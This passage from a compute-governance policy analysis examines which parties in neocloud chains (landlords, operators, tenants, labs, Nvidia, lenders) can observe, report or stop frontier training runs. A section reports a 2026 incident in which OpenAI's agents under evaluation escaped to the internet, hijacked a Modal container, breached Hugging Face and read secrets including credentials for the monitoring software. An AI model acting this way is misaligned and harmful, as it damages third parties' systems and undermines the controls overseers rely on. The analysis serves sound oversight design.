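| Securing | Protect buildings, hardware and networks | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against well-funded experts |
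| Record-keeping | Keep records of customers and how much compute they use | High, because providers already keep most of these records |
| Verifying | Check who the customer is, what kind of job it runs and how large the job is | Likely for large jobs, but not for details of the code or data |
| Enforcing | Limit or cut off access | High for a customer's account, but not for one particular model |

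Under this proposal, providers could keep the detailed records themselves and report only large training runs or suspected violations to the government. A provider could also withhold a large cluster until the lab proved that it had notified the government of its planned run.

Heim and colleagues thought that a US scheme covering American labs would probably need new legislation, because the existing emergency powers dealt with foreign customers. They warned that strict rules in one country could drive labs and providers elsewhere. One remedy they considered was to export advanced chips only to countries with similar oversight.

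The proposal is harder to apply to a neocloud than to a hyperscaler. Heim and colleagues focused on companies that own and operate data centres. For a neocloud, those roles may be split among a landlord, an SPV and the neocloud itself. A law imposing duties on "the compute provider" would have to specify which of these companies it covered.

### What operators can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several more, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack. The table summarises their findings.

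| Data | Does the operator collect it? | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly ever |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes | The likely type and size of the job | Yes, but the job would run less efficiently |
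| Activity of chips and memory inside a server | Sometimes | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the job would run less efficiently |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the customer is training | Not applicable |

Billing records alone give an upper limit on the computing a tenant could have used for training. If an operator rents out 20,000 H100s for 90 days and the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, the tenant can complete about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill doesn't show whether the tenant used the chips for one large training run, for fifty small ones or to answer users' questions.

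Patterns of use can help the operator distinguish these cases. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, software distinguished jobs using ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But researchers ran most of the jobs in such tests themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse on a commercial cluster.

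Even 95 per cent accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator hosts 1,000 jobs, ten of which are large training runs, and its software is wrong 5 per cent of the time:

10 × 95% = 9.5 correct alerts

990 × 5% = 49.5 false alerts

About five out of six alerts would be false. The operator could avoid most of them by checking only customers that rent enough chips for a frontier run. It could also ask those customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate only when the measurements don't fit the declaration.

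This is harder when frontier labs rent bare metal, because the operator may lose its measurements from inside the servers, though it still has the billing records and control of the network. Reinforcement learning could also make the patterns harder to distinguish, because generating attempts resembles ordinary use of a finished model.

### Newer proposals and replies

Two proposals from 2025 would give regulators more direct power over providers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for providers to log all large-scale use under a verified identity and let regulators inspect the logs. Under the treaty that *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes, providers could refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Inspections would help regulators deal with dishonest operators, a problem Heim and colleagues also wanted to address through spot checks and possibly licences.

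*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts more of the burden on AI companies. They would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, share safety test results and report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. Only developers that accepted oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. The paper argues that the shortage of advanced chips gives developers a reason to accept oversight, but this incentive would weaken if chips became plentiful.

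All provider-based schemes are hard to enforce against a customer that splits its work among providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its job over several others. It describes a partial remedy from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would trigger a warning set at half of 10²⁶ operations.

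A lab could use more hosts to stay below the warning level, but this becomes impractical for the largest runs. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would need more than ten hosts to keep each below half the threshold. The lab would have to find that many operators with large free clusters and accept the losses that come with distance. The largest sites are also hard to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that governments can find frontier-scale data centres through satellite images and power grid records.

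Monitoring the use of finished models is much less promising. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud providers report unauthorised use of a model once it consumes more compute than the model's training did. To apply this rule, a provider would need to know which model was running and how much compute was used to train it. A neocloud that rents out bare metal usually knows neither, so the duty would suit a company that hosts the model.

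Everyday use also involves far more customers than training. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts a few identifiable companies running long training jobs with huge numbers of small, often automated requests to models, where monitoring intrudes directly on users' privacy. It also reports the argument that control through large cloud companies is partly obsolete because anyone can download capable open-weight models. This is a strong objection to relying on neoclouds to control how people use models, but a weaker one to placing duties on training, because somebody had to train the open model on a cluster first.

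Identity checks also raise privacy problems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which argues that KYC checks on cloud users conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues propose checking only the few companies that rent enough compute for frontier AI, since European privacy law mainly protects individuals. That seems a good answer for labs, but it would not justify searching the content of everyone's cloud accounts.

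### Three tests for placing a duty

A party is a good choice for a duty if it passes three tests:

1. It can see the relevant fact, such as the size of a cluster or the start of a training run.
2. It can act on that fact by reporting it or by changing what happens.
3. The law can still reach the party, or whoever takes its place, if it is sold or fails.

The table applies the tests to a chain in which a hyperscaler is the tenant and a lab is the end user. "Both" means the party passes the first two tests. "Part" means it passes them only for the part it handles, such as its direct customer. "Act" means it can intervene but doesn't know enough to do so precisely. The last column covers the third test.

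| Party | Identify customers | Report large clusters | Protect weights | Report large training runs | Report incidents | Stop a run on lawful order | Reachable after sale or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Neither | Part | Part | Neither | Part | Act | Yes, because the site can't move |
| Chip owner | Part | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Partly, because it can sell the chips |
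| Lender | Part | Part | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither, before a default | Usually, but it can sell the loan |
| Operator | Part | Both | Part | Part | Part | Act | Partly, because staff and contracts may go |
| Tenant | Both | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Usually, if it is a hyperscaler |
| End user | Part | Part | Both | Both | Both | Both | Partly, because it can sell the weights |
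| Chipmaker | Neither | Part | Part | Neither | Neither | Neither | Yes, in Nvidia's case |

The chip owner passes the first two tests for reporting a cluster because it knows what it owns. But if the owner is an SPV, it usually has no staff of its own, so the operator would have to prepare the report. It makes more sense to put the duty on whoever controls access to the cluster and require the report to name the chip owner, landlord and main lenders.

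The third test is a reason to attach some duties to the cluster as well as to the company. If the law required a licence to operate a large cluster, and lenders took over an SPV and brought in a new operator, that operator would need a licence before letting anyone use the machines. A duty that applied only to CoreWeave by name, or only through one of its contracts, could disappear in the same takeover.

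Laws aimed at developers have a similar weakness. If a lab failed and sold its weights, a buyer that only ran the model might not count as its developer under California's SB 53. A duty to protect the weights would last longer if it also applied to anyone who acquired them.

### From the landlord to OpenAI

Suppose CoreWeave rents a building from a landlord, installs 20,000 H100s and rents the cluster to Microsoft, which provides it to OpenAI. OpenAI trains one model for 90 days on this cluster and another 20,000 H100s in Microsoft's own data centre. The example is hypothetical, although OpenAI probably did use some of the capacity Microsoft rented from CoreWeave.

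The landlord knows that CoreWeave is using about 29 to 40 MW. It may also know who enters the building, but it can infer little from a steady load about what the machines are doing. It has no contract with Microsoft and may not know that OpenAI is involved.

CoreWeave knows that Microsoft has rented the cluster and that the chips could complete about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below a threshold of 10²⁶, so CoreWeave would see no reason to report a large run. It doesn't know who the end user is unless Microsoft tells it.

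Microsoft knows that its customer is OpenAI and that the two clusters together could complete about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. But if OpenAI also used a cluster from Oracle, Microsoft would underestimate the size of the run. Only OpenAI knows the total number of operations, the purpose of the training and the results of its safety tests.

The lab also lacks some information. OpenAI may not know who has keys to the building or whether CoreWeave has missed a loan payment, so it can't be the only party responsible for protecting the weights, even though it knows best how valuable they are.

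An order to stop the run would have different effects at each level. The landlord could cut the power, which would shut down everyone in that part of the building. CoreWeave could cut off the cluster, but if Microsoft had shared it among several customers, all of them would lose service. Microsoft could cut off OpenAI alone, and OpenAI could save its progress and stop only that run. OpenAI could also resume the run somewhere else, so the order would have to forbid that too.

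### How contracts could pass a duty down the chain

A law could require CoreWeave to include certain terms in its contract with Microsoft and make Microsoft include them in its contract with OpenAI:

1. Identify any end user that receives more than a set amount of computing power.
2. Declare any training run above the legal threshold, including compute from other providers.
3. Report incidents that could affect the cluster or outsiders within a fixed time.
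4. Accept a suspension that follows a lawful order, and keep paying rent during it.
5. Put the same terms in any contract with a further customer.

CoreWeave would also need matching terms with its landlord, covering physical security and access for inspectors. Its lenders would have to agree not to treat a lawful suspension as a default. If CoreWeave had transferred Microsoft's contract to an SPV, the SPV would have to accept the terms too.

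The second term addresses the largest loss of information. OpenAI would tell Microsoft that it expected its run to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and Microsoft would pass this figure on to CoreWeave. CoreWeave could then check whether its share of the chips was consistent with the figure. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI could send the full details to the regulator and give its suppliers only a reference number and the expected compute.

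Contracts can only partly enforce public duties. CoreWeave could sue Microsoft for a false declaration but normally couldn't sue OpenAI, with which it has no contract for this cluster. It might also prefer to overlook the breach and keep its customer. The regulator therefore needs a direct claim against the lab.

Terms that applied only to new contracts would also leave many existing clusters uncovered until about 2030, because contracts last about five years. A large tenant could bargain for weaker terms before construction. A law that applied to existing contracts and set minimum terms would avoid both problems, though tenants might demand compensation.

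Statutory duties also survive bankruptcy better than contractual ones, which a company in Chapter 11 can reject. The company must still obey safety laws while it operates, and the automatic stay generally doesn't prevent a regulator from enforcing them.

### The lab judging itself

Only a lab can connect what a model does with how it was trained and tested. But it may lose money, time or its lead over competitors if it reports a serious problem. OpenAI's handling of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates both points.

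An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation either. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

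Once OpenAI recognised the danger, it could act much more precisely than any host. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff stopped the evaluation on 19 July, shut down the family of internal models by 23 July and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. A neocloud could have switched off servers but probably couldn't have found every copy of one model. Even OpenAI overlooked a little-used version from the same family until 29 July.

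Outside review helps only if it covers the right period. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI should have acted earlier. A regulator that appointed the reviewer could set a wider scope.

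How the law defines an incident also affects what must be reported. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models on government order. But its duty to report incidents would not cover those that occur during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI could therefore argue that it didn't have to report an attack that began in a test, even though it reached another company's systems.

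### Did a compute host raise the alarm?

There is no sign that a company hosting OpenAI's computers detected the attack, and the timeline in OpenAI's report mentions no warning from a cloud provider. OpenAI's own security software raised the alert on 19 July after detecting unusual requests from accounts connected with an internal software server. The agents had first reached outside websites through that server 54 days earlier.

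The agents also took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They first ran their own code there on 9 July and soon had full control of the application's container. Modal confirmed that its platform and the separation between its customers had not been compromised. The agents' activity may have looked to Modal like the customer's own work, which a host generally isn't supposed to inspect.

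OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected the intruders and begun to contain them before OpenAI contacted it with findings of its own. But Hugging Face was the victim and was monitoring its own systems, so the case is little evidence of what a neocloud could see inside a tenant's cluster. It does suggest that victims and labs should report incidents to the same authority. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI found the connection only on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. An authority with reports from both might have found it sooner.

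This is only one incident, and OpenAI wrote the timeline, but it fits Heim and colleagues' account of what hosts can observe. The agents broke into computers mainly through software and stolen credentials, methods that could have little effect on a cluster's power use or bill. A neocloud is more likely to notice a very large training run than a small group of agents misusing the machines it has rented out.

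The incident also strengthens the case for giving the operator a way to stop a cluster. About two and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the software that had raised the alert. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about three hours later. If agents had disabled OpenAI's controls, an operator that could cut off the cluster from outside would have been valuable. The operator's controls would have to be separate from the lab's, or the agents might disable both.

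### The operator's dependence on its tenants

An operator that gets a quarter or more of its revenue from one tenant has a strong reason not to report that tenant, which could take its next contract elsewhere. Heim and colleagues worried especially about providers with close financial ties to labs, since providers and labs both benefit from rapid progress in AI. They suggested outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and limits on such partnerships.

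Fixed rules would leave the operator less room to favour its tenants. If operators must report every cluster above a certain size, they don't have to accuse a customer of anything, and inspectors can check the reports against power records and chip sales. The law could also protect operators from lawsuits when they report in good faith, as US law does for banks that report suspicious transactions.

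An operator that competes with its tenant might instead be too willing to suspend it. SpaceX, for example, could use a safety concern as an excuse to interrupt Anthropic's training. It would therefore be safer to let operators suspend a lab only when a regulator or court orders it, except in narrowly defined emergencies, which the regulator would review immediately afterwards.

### Conditions from Nvidia and lenders

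Nvidia could impose requirements on nearly every neocloud at once, because they all need its chips. It could refuse to supply companies that didn't register their clusters or meet a security standard. A government would then have to deal with one large company instead of dozens of small ones.

Nvidia's shares in neoclouds, revenue deals and guarantees also give it a financial interest in keeping those clusters busy. If it enforced safety conditions itself, it could be lenient with its partners and strict with neoclouds that bought rival chips. Once it has sold the chips, it also has no direct way to stop them from running.

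Nvidia would be more useful as a source of records. Heim and colleagues discuss a registry in which companies report sales and transfers of advanced chips. Nvidia could report the first sale, and server makers and later owners could report the rest. Regulators could compare these records with operators' reports to find missing clusters. The registry would also need to record changes in who controls an SPV, because lenders can take over the company without transferring any chips.

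Lenders can make a loan depend on almost any condition, but even a short suspension could worry them. In the illustrative $1 billion cluster, the tenant pays $400 million a year, so two weeks without rent would cost about $15 million. At 6 per cent interest, debt-service cover for the year would fall from 1.39 to 1.31. That would breach a minimum of 1.35, like the one in CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, although income would still cover the year's debt payments.

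A licence for large clusters would give lenders a financial reason to care about compliance. If the operator could lose its right to rent out the machines, lenders would probably make the licence a condition of the loan and check that the operator kept it. They could do this without judging whether a model was dangerous.
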